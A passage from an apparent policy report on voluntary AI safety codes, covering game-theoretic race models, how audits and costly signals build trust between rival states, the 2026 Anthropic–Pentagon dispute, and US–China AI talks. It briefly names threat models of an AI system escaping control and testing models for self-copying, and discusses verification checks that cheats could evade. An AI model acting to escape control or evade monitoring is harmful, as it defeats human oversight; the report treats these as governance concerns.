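Signing is attractive in the model because signatories work safely only when their rival has signed too, and work unsafely against a company that refuses. At p = 0.5, a refuser therefore gets 0.375, while two signatories get 0.5 each. If signatories worked safely regardless, a refuser would get 0.75 and nobody would be allowed to punish it. The main AI codes read more like this second arrangement, since companies that sign promise to test their models whether or not their competitors have signed.

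In *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, Han (2022) adds that promises help when the benefit of cooperating justifies the cost of arranging them, and when those who break them owe enough compensation to make false promises unprofitable. This finding comes from the group's wider work on cooperation.

### Does anyone see the cheating, and does anyone act?

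In the model, the rival or the institution notices every unsafe round as soon as it is over. Outsiders would find it much harder to notice a skipped safety test. In the example, suppose an institution imposes the penalty of 1, which cuts the cheat's speed by two-thirds, but discovers the cheating only after k rounds. By round 100, when the honest company finishes, the cheat has covered 50 + k steps, so it wins if it stays hidden for more than 50 rounds.

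The type of penalty matters too. Han and colleagues also tested a rule under which unsafe companies could be caught in any round and lose that round's earnings. When the prize was close, the rule made little difference because it did not slow those companies down. A fine much smaller than the prize would presumably have just as little effect.

The model also assumes that someone will punish companies that break their promise. Some simulated companies do so automatically, even when it ruins them. Others sign and behave well but leave the punishing to their peers, which is another form of free riding. Real competitors have few lawful ways to slow each other down, and a real signatory can withdraw before it is penalized, if its code includes a penalty at all. Governments and courts have stronger tools, but they may not use them against AI companies.

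The last big assumption in the basic model is that a disaster ruins only the company that caused it. Han and colleagues tested a version in which the safe rival also loses some or all of its earnings, and the boundaries of the dilemma didn't move when the prize was close. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a safe company racing an unsafe one has already lost the prize and has little else to lose.

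Neither version counts harm to the public, so the model's finding that unsafe work is collectively better applies only to the companies in the race. At p = 0.2, for example, two unsafe companies get 0.6 each and two safe ones get 0.5, so freedom to take risks looks like the right policy. But if the disaster also cost the public more than about two-thirds of the prize, the expected damage would outweigh the companies' gain. Askell and colleagues expect companies to invest too little in preventing such harm, partly because a large enough disaster would cost more than the company or its insurer could pay. For dangers of that size, letting companies decline to sign is a weakness of voluntary codes, though the 2021 paper presents it as an advantage.

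### How people play the race

Real decision-makers don't simply copy whatever earns the most. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a version of the race with the same two speeds, 1 and 1.5. Three groups faced maximum setback risks of 10%, 60% and 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would behave more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that each person's taste for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. People often chose unsafe work even when the risk could reach 90%.

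The best predictor of a player's move was the opponent's previous one, with players more likely to make an unsafe move after their opponent had. Despite the title, the evidence on falling behind is shakier, since the effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed. The experiment also involved no promises or penalties, so it can't show whether a code would have helped. It does suggest that people in a race pay more attention to their rival than to the size of the danger.

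### What makes cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues identify five things that make a developer more likely to cooperate on safety, and four of them correspond to numbers in the table above:

1. **High trust.** The company thinks its rival will probably cooperate.
2. **Shared upside.** Both do well if both are safe (the 0.5).
3. **Low exposure.** A safe company doesn't lose much if its rival cheats. In the example it loses everything and gets 0.
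4. **Low advantage.** Cheating a safe rival brings little extra (the 0.75).
5. **Shared downside.** Both do badly if both are unsafe (the 0.375).

A promise without a penalty can directly change only the first of these, and at p = 0.5 that isn't enough, because even a company certain that its rival will be safe gets 0.75 by cheating and 0.5 by keeping its word. An unenforced code could even do harm, since a company that believes a false promise and works safely gets 0, while a more suspicious one would have got 0.375.

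At p = 0.7, cheating a safe rival brings only 0.45, so a company that is sure its rival will be safe now prefers to be safe too. If the rival cheats, though, a safe company still gets 0, while an unsafe one gets 0.225. On average, being safe is the better choice once the company is about 82% confident that its rival will be safe. For s = 1.5, trust can change a company's choice in this way when p is between 0.67 and 0.78, the top quarter of the dilemma range. A code without penalties could do some good there if companies believed each other.

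Rivals have reason to doubt a safety promise, because a company that plans to cheat also gains from being believed. At p = 0.7, its payoff is 0.45 against a trusting rival and 0.225 against a suspicious one, so it would make the same promise as an honest company. *The AI Risk Spectrum* goes further, arguing that companies cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without outside enforcement. The race model supports that view for most of the dilemma range. Han and colleagues showed in 2021 that a promise with a penalty attached works, which is weak evidence for codes without penalties.

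Penalties change the fourth and fifth items on the list by making unsafe work less profitable. Askell and colleagues think this is why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, don't generally keep lowering their safety standards to get ahead of each other. Regulation, liability, customers and the industry's own rules have made carelessness expensive for them.

The paper also recommends measures that companies could begin themselves. They could correct exaggerated beliefs about how far their interests conflict, and do safety research together, which gives each company the results and a view of what the others are working on. They could also open more of their work to outside scrutiny. Askell and colleagues suggest doing this gradually, with each company revealing a little more as the others do the same, so that no company could gain much by cheating at any one step.

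## How could a company's promise make other countries trust it?

The argument that a company's promise can build trust abroad has five premises:

1. Foreign governments fear what AI developers do.
2. A code describes safe conduct in terms that mean the same thing across borders.
3. Foreign governments can see whether a developer complies.
4. The developer keeps complying under pressure, including pressure from its own government.
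5. Seeing this changes what foreign governments do.

The argument holds only if all five claims are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it were, the chance that all five are true would be only about one in three. So a company can faithfully follow a well-written code and still have no effect abroad.

### Do foreign governments fear the developers?

Carelessness with AI in one country can hurt people in another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of an insecure system that helps terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction and a system that escapes control and does damage worldwide.

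Governments may also fear deliberate attack. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider whether very powerful AI could let the United States threaten its rivals' survival, for instance through devastating cyberattacks or new weapons. They are not certain this is possible, but a rival that believes it is might strike first or recklessly develop its own AI to keep up.

A safety code does little to reduce other countries' fear of attack. A company could test its models thoroughly, secure their weights, and then sell them to its country's armed forces without breaking any of the main codes. Foreign officials may not even see the company as separate from the state. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go. The military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension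 of American power. Patell and Guest therefore direct most of their proposals at the US government rather than at companies.

Fear of accidents, theft and criminal misuse is still worth reducing, and developers control much of what causes it. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also point out that AI companies may have interests at odds with those of the countries where they are based. If foreign officials believe this, they can learn something from a company's promise that they don't learn from its government's promises.

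### Does a code mean the same thing abroad?

If two countries use the same names for tests, thresholds and incidents, an official in one can ask a developer in the other a precise question and compare the answer with what companies at home say. A voluntary code is an easy way to agree on these names. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) argue in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* that non-binding measures need fewer negotiating parties than treaties, can start small, and can become more specific as people learn what the technology does.

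People can agree on words without agreeing on what they mean. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) notes that Western academics and technology employees wrote many of the early AI principles, and that agreement on such principles can hide deeper disagreements. For example, two governments might both endorse limits on "severe risk" when one means pathogens and the other means political unrest. Language can also divide countries. CSET warns that when Washington promotes "democratic AI", it may alienate partners who don't share democratic values and invite charges of hypocrisy.

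Defenders of codes can answer that countries can share technical descriptions without sharing values. Brundage and colleagues recommend "verifiable claims", which are falsifiable statements that people can support or undermine with evidence. For example, a company could say "No more than 40 employees can copy the weights of our unreleased models" instead of "We take security seriously." The claim about employees would mean much the same thing to readers in Beijing and Paris.

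Even rivals may be able to agree on how to test such claims. Shoker and colleagues observe that research on making models safer is partly separate from research on making them more capable, so a company can publish a safety test without teaching a competitor how to build a better model. This is less true of tests for dangerous abilities, since a good test of whether a model can help someone work with pathogens also shows what that help would look like.

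### Can a foreign government see whether a company complies?

Brundage and colleagues compare AI with air travel. Passengers don't trust an aircraft manufacturer because of its publicity about safety. They trust it because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that surround flying. The paper describes three groups of tools that could do a similar job for AI:

- **Institutional tools** include external audits, red-teaming, rewards for finding flaws, and sharing reports of incidents.
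- **Software tools** include audit trails, which are records of how people built and used a system, and methods for interpreting what goes on inside a model.
- **Hardware tools** include secure chips and precise measurement of computing power, which could support a company's claim about the size of a project.

Such tools matter more than signatures because careless firms may sign a safety code almost as readily as careful ones. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% probability that a foreign firm is careful, and that 95% of careful firms and 90% of careless ones would sign. Out of 1,000 such firms, 400 would be careful and 600 careless, and 380 of the careful firms and 540 of the careless ones would sign. About 41% of the 920 signatories would be careful, so a signature should raise the government's estimate by only about one percentage point.

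Suppose that 400 of 1,000 firms are careful, and that 90% of careful firms and 30% of careless ones would pass an audit. Then 360 careful firms and 180 careless ones pass, so the chance that a firm is careful rises from 40% to about 67% if it passes.

| What the government learns | Share of careful firms that do this | Share of careless firms that do this | Probability that the firm is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
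| Nothing | | | 40% |
| It signed | 95% | 90% | 41% |
| It refused to sign | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| It passed the audit | 90% | 30% | 67% |
| It failed the audit | 10% | 70% | 9% |

How much the government learns from a signature or a passed audit depends on how much more likely careful firms are than careless ones to sign or pass. Careful firms are three times as likely to pass the audit but only 1.06 times as likely to sign. When nearly all firms sign, the government learns more from a refusal than from a signature.

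A foreign government usually sees only a report of the audit, perhaps from an auditor whom the firm pays, in a country whose institutions the government may distrust. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that the audit is a formality that every firm passes, its confidence that the firm is complying rises to only about 58% after a pass.

The reports that companies publish with new models, often called system cards, have a similar weakness. Shoker and colleagues say that outsiders have trouble checking these reports because the cards often describe the original model, while the public gets a version with extra safety training. Rival states may also have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do.

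Better evidence would help with these problems. A second, independent audit as good as the first would raise 67% to about 86%. The foreign government could choose the second auditor or send its own experts to join the red team. Shoker and colleagues recommend joint red-teaming for this reason. But independence is hard to arrange, because two auditors who rely on the same company for access can make the same mistake. Brundage and colleagues concede that some important claims can't be verified, and that verification won't make developers responsible unless governments and standards bodies also give them reasons to act responsibly.

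### Would the promise survive pressure from the company's own government?

A company has reasons to resist pressure from its government. If it gives in, it may lose foreign customers and some of its staff. Courts in some countries can also overrule the government. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested how far these protections go.

US defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The contract terms allowed most military work but banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in late 2025 to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude wasn't safe for either use.

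On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would cut it off from military business. He also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge later pointed out that Hegseth was treating the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth made the designation formal.

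Two courts then reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority relied on a 2018 procurement law and found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), written on 20 November, said the court would probably agree. Until it does, the September ruling stands.

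A foreign government could find Anthropic's behaviour encouraging. The company kept its restrictions even though doing so risked an agreement worth up to $200 million and much of its other business with the US government and defence contractors. A company that cared little about the restrictions would probably have dropped them.

The US government's behaviour is less encouraging. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that a national security directive in June required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the appeals ruling leaves American companies at risk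 of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Foreign officials may conclude that if a careful company refuses, its government will buy from a less careful one.

Suppose the firm in the example has passed its audit, so the foreign government thinks there is a 67% chance that it is careful. If the foreign government also sees a 30% chance that the firm's own government will override the promise, the chance that the firm is both careful and free to keep its promise is only about 47%.

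Anthropic's restrictions on the Pentagon's use of Claude gave little protection to people outside the United States. The ban on mass surveillance protected only Americans, and the contract terms allowed Claude to be used for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The California court also found that Anthropic couldn't enforce its terms by technical means or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Even if the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions, Anthropic couldn't have told a foreign government whether the Pentagon was following them.

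The dispute also shows how hard it is to trust an AI model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that the two judges who later formed the majority suggested that Claude's unpredictability and the government's distrust of Anthropic were reason enough to see a risk. The Pentagon had given the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Foreign governments know far less about it and could easily reach the same conclusion.

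Defenders of voluntary codes can reply that this was a contract dispute, and that most codes don't restrict what a government may do with a model. A government that rejects limits on its armed forces may still want its companies to test models and protect them from theft, as the White House did when it negotiated the 2026 Accord. Government pressure can also make companies more cautious. Chatham House notes that OpenAI reportedly limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the US government's request.

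That seems right, but it limits what a code can achieve. The promises most likely to last are the ones the company's own government also wants kept. These can reassure other countries about accidents and theft, but not about deliberate attack.

### Would the foreign government do anything differently?

Baker and colleagues explain that states, like competing companies, may refuse to hold back if they can't trust others to do the same. Reliable evidence of caution abroad would make caution at home less risky, but it would also have to make officials confident enough to change their policy. If they would relax their own programme only when they were 60% sure that a foreign developer was careful, the audit in the example (67%) would change the policy, but the signature (41%) would not.

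Offensive realists, a school of international relations theorists, think such evidence rarely matters. They argue that each state has to assume the worst about the others, because no higher authority protects it and intentions are hard to read. A hostile state can behave well while little is at stake and wait for a better opportunity, and even a peaceful state won't risk cooperating when a lot is at stake.

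Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, offers the best-known reply. Trustworthy states can reassure each other, he argues, if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out his model and test it. Two states meet twice and choose each time whether to cooperate. A benign state prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other, while a hostile state prefers exploitation. Neither knows which kind it faces. Yoder and Haynes used these payoffs, in dollars, for the second meeting:

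| Outcome | Payoff to a benign state | Payoff to a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 2/3 |
| It exploits the other | 2/3 | 1 |
| Neither cooperates | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The other exploits it | 0 | 0 |

The first meeting has the same payoffs multiplied by a number α, which represents how much is at stake in it. Let t be the probability, in each state's eyes, that the other is benign. Cooperation at the first meeting identifies a benign state if hostile states find it too expensive to copy and benign states still find it worthwhile:

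- **A hostile state** that cooperates to look benign gives up α/3 at the first meeting. With probability t it then gets to exploit a trusting partner and gains 2/3. Pretending doesn't pay if α/3 is greater than 2t/3, which means α > 2t.
- **A benign state** that cooperates gains α/3 if its partner is benign and loses α/3 if its partner is hostile, so when t is below one half it expects to lose α(1 − 2t)/3. But with probability t it gains 2/3 at the second meeting, from mutual cooperation. The risk is worth taking if α < 2t/(1 − 2t).

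For any t between zero and one half, some values of α satisfy both conditions. Kydd's answer to the realists is therefore that, however little two benign states trust each other, some first step is large enough to be convincing and small enough to risk. At t = 0.4, α can be anything between 0.8 and 4, but at t = 0.1 it has to lie between 0.2 and 0.25. Deeply suspicious governments would have to choose the size of their first step almost exactly, without knowing the payoffs.

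Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play this game for money. Signals worked much as Kydd predicted. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves when the stakes were lowest and nearly 85% when they were highest. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often at the second meeting when the stakes had been intermediate. But the effects were weaker than in the model. When players started with only a one-in-three chance of meeting a benign partner, benign pairs failed to cooperate at the second meeting 60–80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes.

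Students playing for about a dollar are a poor stand-in for governments. Still, the experiment was an easy test for the theory, since players knew the true odds and saw every move. Foreign officials watching an AI company would not know the odds or see everything it did. The results suggest that evidence of good conduct can change what a government does, but is least effective between countries that distrust each other most.

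In Kydd's terms, signing a code is a first step that risks too little to be convincing. Halting all development would be convincing, but it is more than even careful companies would accept. Delaying a profitable release for a month of outside testing may fall between the two.

### Five routes by which trust might grow

A common vocabulary prevents misunderstandings. If a company reports that a model has crossed a threshold, foreign officials need to know whether this means a laboratory result or an emergency. Shared terms make other evidence easier to interpret, but using them isn't evidence that a company is trustworthy, because a dishonest company can learn them as easily as an honest one.

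Exchanging information can help even if nobody's intentions change. During the Cold War, rival states used confidence-building measures, such as inviting observers to military exercises that might otherwise look like preparations for war. Shoker and colleagues report on a workshop, hosted by OpenAI and a laboratory at Berkeley, that looked for equivalents for AI. Participants suggested crisis hotlines, system cards, marks on AI-generated content, joint exercises, and sharing incident reports, data and tests.

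The participants discussed sharing incidents but couldn't settle what counts as an incident, why a company would report one, or how others would know a report was accurate. Other industries have got round some of these problems by removing names from the data or sending reports to a trusted third party. A communication channel also works only if people use it. In February 2023, for example, China's military refused a hotline call from the US defence secretary after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States.

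**Costly signals** are acts that a careless actor would find more expensive than a careful one. CSET describes four ways to attach a cost to a promise:

- **Tying hands:** making a public commitment, such as a promise to test models, that would be embarrassing to break.
- **Sunk costs:** spending money at the start, for instance on test facilities.
- **Instalment costs:** accepting a continuing expense, such as keeping accounts of how a data centre uses its chips.
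- **Reducible costs:** paying at the start for something that can later earn the money back, such as research into models whose workings people can understand.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, tested all four mechanisms in experiments. Each made promises more believable when costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when costs were low.

Expense alone doesn't make a signal convincing. Patell and Guest argue that sunk costs would work badly as a signal for a state close to overwhelming power, because an aggressive state would gain even more than a restrained one from seeming harmless and would accept those costs just as readily. A careless company could likewise fund an impressive safety laboratory if the resulting trust opened foreign markets to it. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a deposit that a state would lose if it broke its word. A company could try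 something similar by depositing money with a neutral body that would return it only if auditors found no breach.

Anthropic may have sent a costly signal in April 2026. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the company published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release publicly because of its hacking abilities. Instead, it gave access to selected technology partners so they could strengthen their defences. Holding back one's best model means giving up sales, which a careless company would be less willing to do. But a government whose country's firms weren't among the partners might see the model as a powerful American hacking tool, and fear the United States more even if it trusted Anthropic more.

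Askell and colleagues suggest that companies open up gradually. **Reciprocity** would extend this approach to countries, with each side taking a further step only after the other has answered the last one. Neither side has to believe that the other means well, only that it will respond to what it sees. But a company's step may have no obvious counterpart abroad. If an American developer delays a release, a foreign government can't delay one of its own unless it controls a developer, and a foreign company may use the time to catch up.

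**Habits of contact between experts** build up more slowly. Researchers who meet regularly, often in unofficial talks known as Track II diplomacy, learn how their counterparts think and whom to call when something goes wrong. Patell and Guest value repeated contact because a state's intentions can change, for instance under a new leader, and last year's reassurance may be out of date. They also warn that private assurances are easy to give and so prove little. Joint exercises provide better evidence because experts can watch each other work. But the experts seldom decide what their governments do.

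### What verification between states could add

A company can describe only its own activities, however open it is, so it can't prove that its government has no secret project or that another company in the same country is complying. Baker and colleagues divide the problem into checking that the AI work a country declares follows the agreed rules and checking that there is no large undeclared work. Companies could help a great deal with declared work, but only governments could open a whole country to inspection.

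Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how such checks might proceed:

1. **Find the chips.** Inspectors visit data centres, count the specialised chips that AI needs, and install cameras to make sure the chips stay there. They also track new chips from the factories, of which there are few.
2. **Account for their use.** Each data centre keeps a record of what its chips do. Inspectors repeat parts of the declared work in a data centre that both countries trust, and check that the results match.
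3. **Look for a gap.** Suppose 10,000 chips run for 30 days, which makes 7.2 million chip-hours, and inspectors can account for 7 million. If a forbidden training run would need a million, these chips can't have done it.
4. **Test the right model.** Secure hardware confirms that the model under test is the same one that the developer has put into use. It runs only programs that both countries have approved, so the inspectors don't get to copy the model.

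Baker and colleagues would add whistleblower protections, staff interviews, and ordinary intelligence work, so that anyone cheating would have to get past several independent checks. They also propose monitoring devices built into AI chips or attached to them.

A company that turns away foreign inspectors may just be protecting trade secrets, but if an agreement between states gave inspectors a right of access, turning them away could itself count as a violation, or at least as a sign of one. Such an agreement would also bind the company's own government, which no company's promise can do.

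Methods for verifying compliance aren't ready to replace company disclosure. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, although countries could begin physical inspections immediately if they were willing to admit inspectors. Developers are also getting better at spreading a training run across many small data centres, which gives inspectors more places to watch. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats can evade the chip-based and device-based checks until researchers make substantial progress. They add that checking compliance with a technical rule doesn't show that the rule makes anyone safer.

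Voluntary codes could help with research on monitoring devices. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies commit to pilot programmes. A developer could let outsiders install devices in one of its data centres and then pay other people to try to fool the devices. Governments would learn which devices work before they had to rely on them in an agreement with a rival.

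## Have codes narrowed distrust between rival states?

No public evidence shows that a voluntary code has made the United States or China trust the other country's AI developers more. Most codes had little chance of doing so, because companies from only one of the two countries signed them.

### Who signs with whom

The Hiroshima Process brings together the G7 countries, which do not include China, and partners that support its approach. All six companies that signed the 2026 White House Accord are American, and all 17 that signed the safety commitments of China's AI Industry Alliance in December 2024 are Chinese.

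The Seoul commitments are the main exception. Their 20 signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three Chinese developers (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). The text is harder to dismiss as one side's propaganda because companies in rival countries made the same promises and neither Washington nor Beijing sponsored it.

Even so, the Seoul list leaves out much of the Chinese industry. Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek signed the Alliance's commitments but not the Seoul ones.

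### The Chinese companies' record at Seoul

Every Seoul signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. Zhang and colleagues, who counted published frameworks through December 2025, report that none of the three Chinese companies had published one by then, and neither had five of the other 17 signatories.

All three Chinese companies were among the eight of 20 that lacked frameworks. If those eight had been chosen at random, they would have included all three about one time in 20. That suggests a real difference between the Chinese companies and the others, but three companies are a tiny sample, and they may have lagged for reasons other than nationality, such as having smaller safety teams.

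These companies have a partial excuse, because the Seoul text defines frontier AI narrowly and they could argue that none of their models qualifies. But the promise to publish a framework had a deadline and didn't depend on how good a company's models were.

There is little sign of a change in 2026. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which the Beijing-based World Internet Conference published in November, surveys what companies have written about safety. It cites documents from Huawei, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent but none from the three Seoul signatories, although two MiniMax employees contributed to the report. The survey isn't presented as complete, so it may have missed a framework.

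### China's own commitments

Zhang and colleagues quote several promises from the 2024 text of the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. Companies would assess their models before release and keep testing them afterwards, using red-teaming and "alignment checks", which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They would also fix vulnerabilities promptly and set up a system for managing them.

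The Chinese text is stronger on that last point than the 2023 White House commitments, which never required a company to fix what its testers found. But none of the quoted promises specifies how dangerous a model must be before a company holds it back, or names anyone outside the company who would check.

A second version of the Alliance's commitments came out in July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Signatories now promised to look harder at the abuse of AI "in frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues think may refer to catastrophic misuse. Five companies that hadn't signed the first version signed this one.

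Part of the text repeats Chinese law. Since August 2023, companies have had to register any generative model that could influence public opinion, and pass a security assessment, before releasing it. A foreign government learns little from a promise to do what the law already requires. The assessment also differs from most safety frameworks in what it covers, which includes whether a model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and works reliably. According to Zhang and colleagues, China's rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes.

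The voluntary commitments could therefore add most on catastrophic risks if companies published what they found, but few do. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it didn't publish the results. The tests may have made its models safer, but unpublished results can't reassure officials in Washington.

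A nonprofit laboratory has come closer than these companies to a Western-style safety framework. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a model framework for developers to adopt, with two kinds of threshold:

- **Yellow lines** are early warnings. A developer whose model approaches one adds protections and oversight before going further.
- **Red lines** mark unacceptable risk. A model that crosses one may face limits on further development or release.

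The framework sets thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. For biological risks, it recommends two tests developed largely by American researchers, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. A second version followed in July 2026. The framework is voluntary, but it suggests that at least some Chinese experts accept the approach behind the Seoul commitments.

### A Chinese-led account from November 2026

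The World Internet Conference report cites the Seoul and Alliance commitments as parts of the same trend. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei contributed to the report, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, was one of three people who led the programme behind it. The report doesn't represent the Chinese government.

The paper gives an optimistic account of companies, describing them as moving from principles towards specific requirements in how they develop and release models. But it also accepts that outsiders can't easily tell from a company's statements alone whether its safeguards are fully in place. Critics of American companies make the same complaint, so experts on both sides at least agree on this problem.

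The same World Internet Conference programme was blunter about governments a year earlier. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) said that some countries were using export controls and "technological blockades" to gain an advantage, and that this zero-sum thinking left less room for cooperation. If people in Beijing see the problem this way, better conduct by American developers would address only a small part of it.

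### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Official contact on AI grew during 2026 while relations remained hostile. Shortly before President Trump visited Beijing in May, the White House issued a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Experts disagreed about what the visit achieved. Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) published the view that the visit had helped move AI into a more pragmatic dialogue. Stanford's DigiChina project, in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, wrote of the "uncertain promise" of the new channels for talks.

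President Xi Jinping made a return visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November, and on a communication channel for AI incidents. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had worked on the channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before.

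The two governments' announcements, both quoted in the International Business Times story *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), nearly match, but they use different names for the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", while China's State Council still called it AI in its English statement, as did the state news agency Xinhua in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Two governments that publish different names for the technology may also struggle to agree on what counts as an incident.

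Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) valued the summit for creating working groups that could stop disputes from escalating, though it produced no major breakthroughs.

The day after the visit ended, Trump rejected combining American and Chinese work on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters (Al Jazeera, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). The Accord, a voluntary code with six American companies, followed days later. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) presented it as the president's response to concerns about AI, alongside his refusal to work with China.

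The leaders met again in November at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control.

Trump and Xi did agree on one point, according to Bessent, who said on 20 November that both leaders believed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Eight days later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work.

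### Did anyone rely on company codes?

Nothing officials said in public suggests that they relied on company codes, though they may have discussed them in private. The two governments mentioned no company, code or safety framework in the sentences announcing the dialogue and the incident channel.

Trump said he was refusing to cooperate because the United States is ahead. He didn't say that Chinese developers had broken their promises, and full compliance with the commitments made at Seoul wouldn't have resolved his objection. The agreement on military decisions also covers a subject that the main codes leave out.

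Codes could be more useful to the incident channel. Berkowitz notes that it's unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it, or what each side would tell the other. Existing rules and codes offer several starting points, which Zhang and colleagues describe:

- California's SB 53 gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- The EU code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.
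- Chinese guidance from September 2025 sorts AI security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

None of these texts settles whether the US government should alert the Chinese government if an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's network but hurts nobody. They do give negotiators definitions to compare. Companies' promises to report incidents matter too, because the US government can't warn China about an incident the company never reported.

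### Common ground, or another government's promise?

Supporters of codes can argue that treaties are out of reach for now, since Trump told the Shenzhen meeting that he opposed global rules. Companies can sign a code without either president conceding anything.

The codes and frameworks also show that American and Chinese experts fear similar things. Zhang and colleagues compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds with the risks listed in China's official AI Safety Governance Framework. Both sides include biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If the governments ever negotiate seriously, their experts won't have to start by arguing about what is dangerous. The World Internet Conference report suggests that, as a modest first step, countries keep their different systems but make their test results, incident categories and emergency procedures more compatible.

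This argument shows that codes can make cooperation easier to organise, but not that they create trust. Two governments can fear the same accident while each expects the other to cause it.

Sceptics think a government will discount any promise that a rival government has influenced. For example, in early 2026 Chinese regulators restricted the use of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in government agencies and state-owned companies, and China's Alliance issued its own security guidance in response to the same concerns. An American official could see the Alliance as a responsible industry body or as an arm of the Chinese state. Chinese officials have similar grounds to be suspicious of the Accord, because the US president announced it and the White House sets its deadlines.

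The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports the sceptics, but their argument is weaker for accidents and criminal misuse. Beijing, like Washington, does not want a Chinese model to help a terrorist spread a disease. A company that fears its regulator has an extra reason to test for this, so state influence may make its promise to do so more believable.

For these risks, the lack of published evidence is a bigger obstacle than the Alliance's ties to the state. If DeepSeek published its tests in enough detail, foreign experts could try to repeat them, no matter who had encouraged the company to run them.

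### What would count as increased trust?

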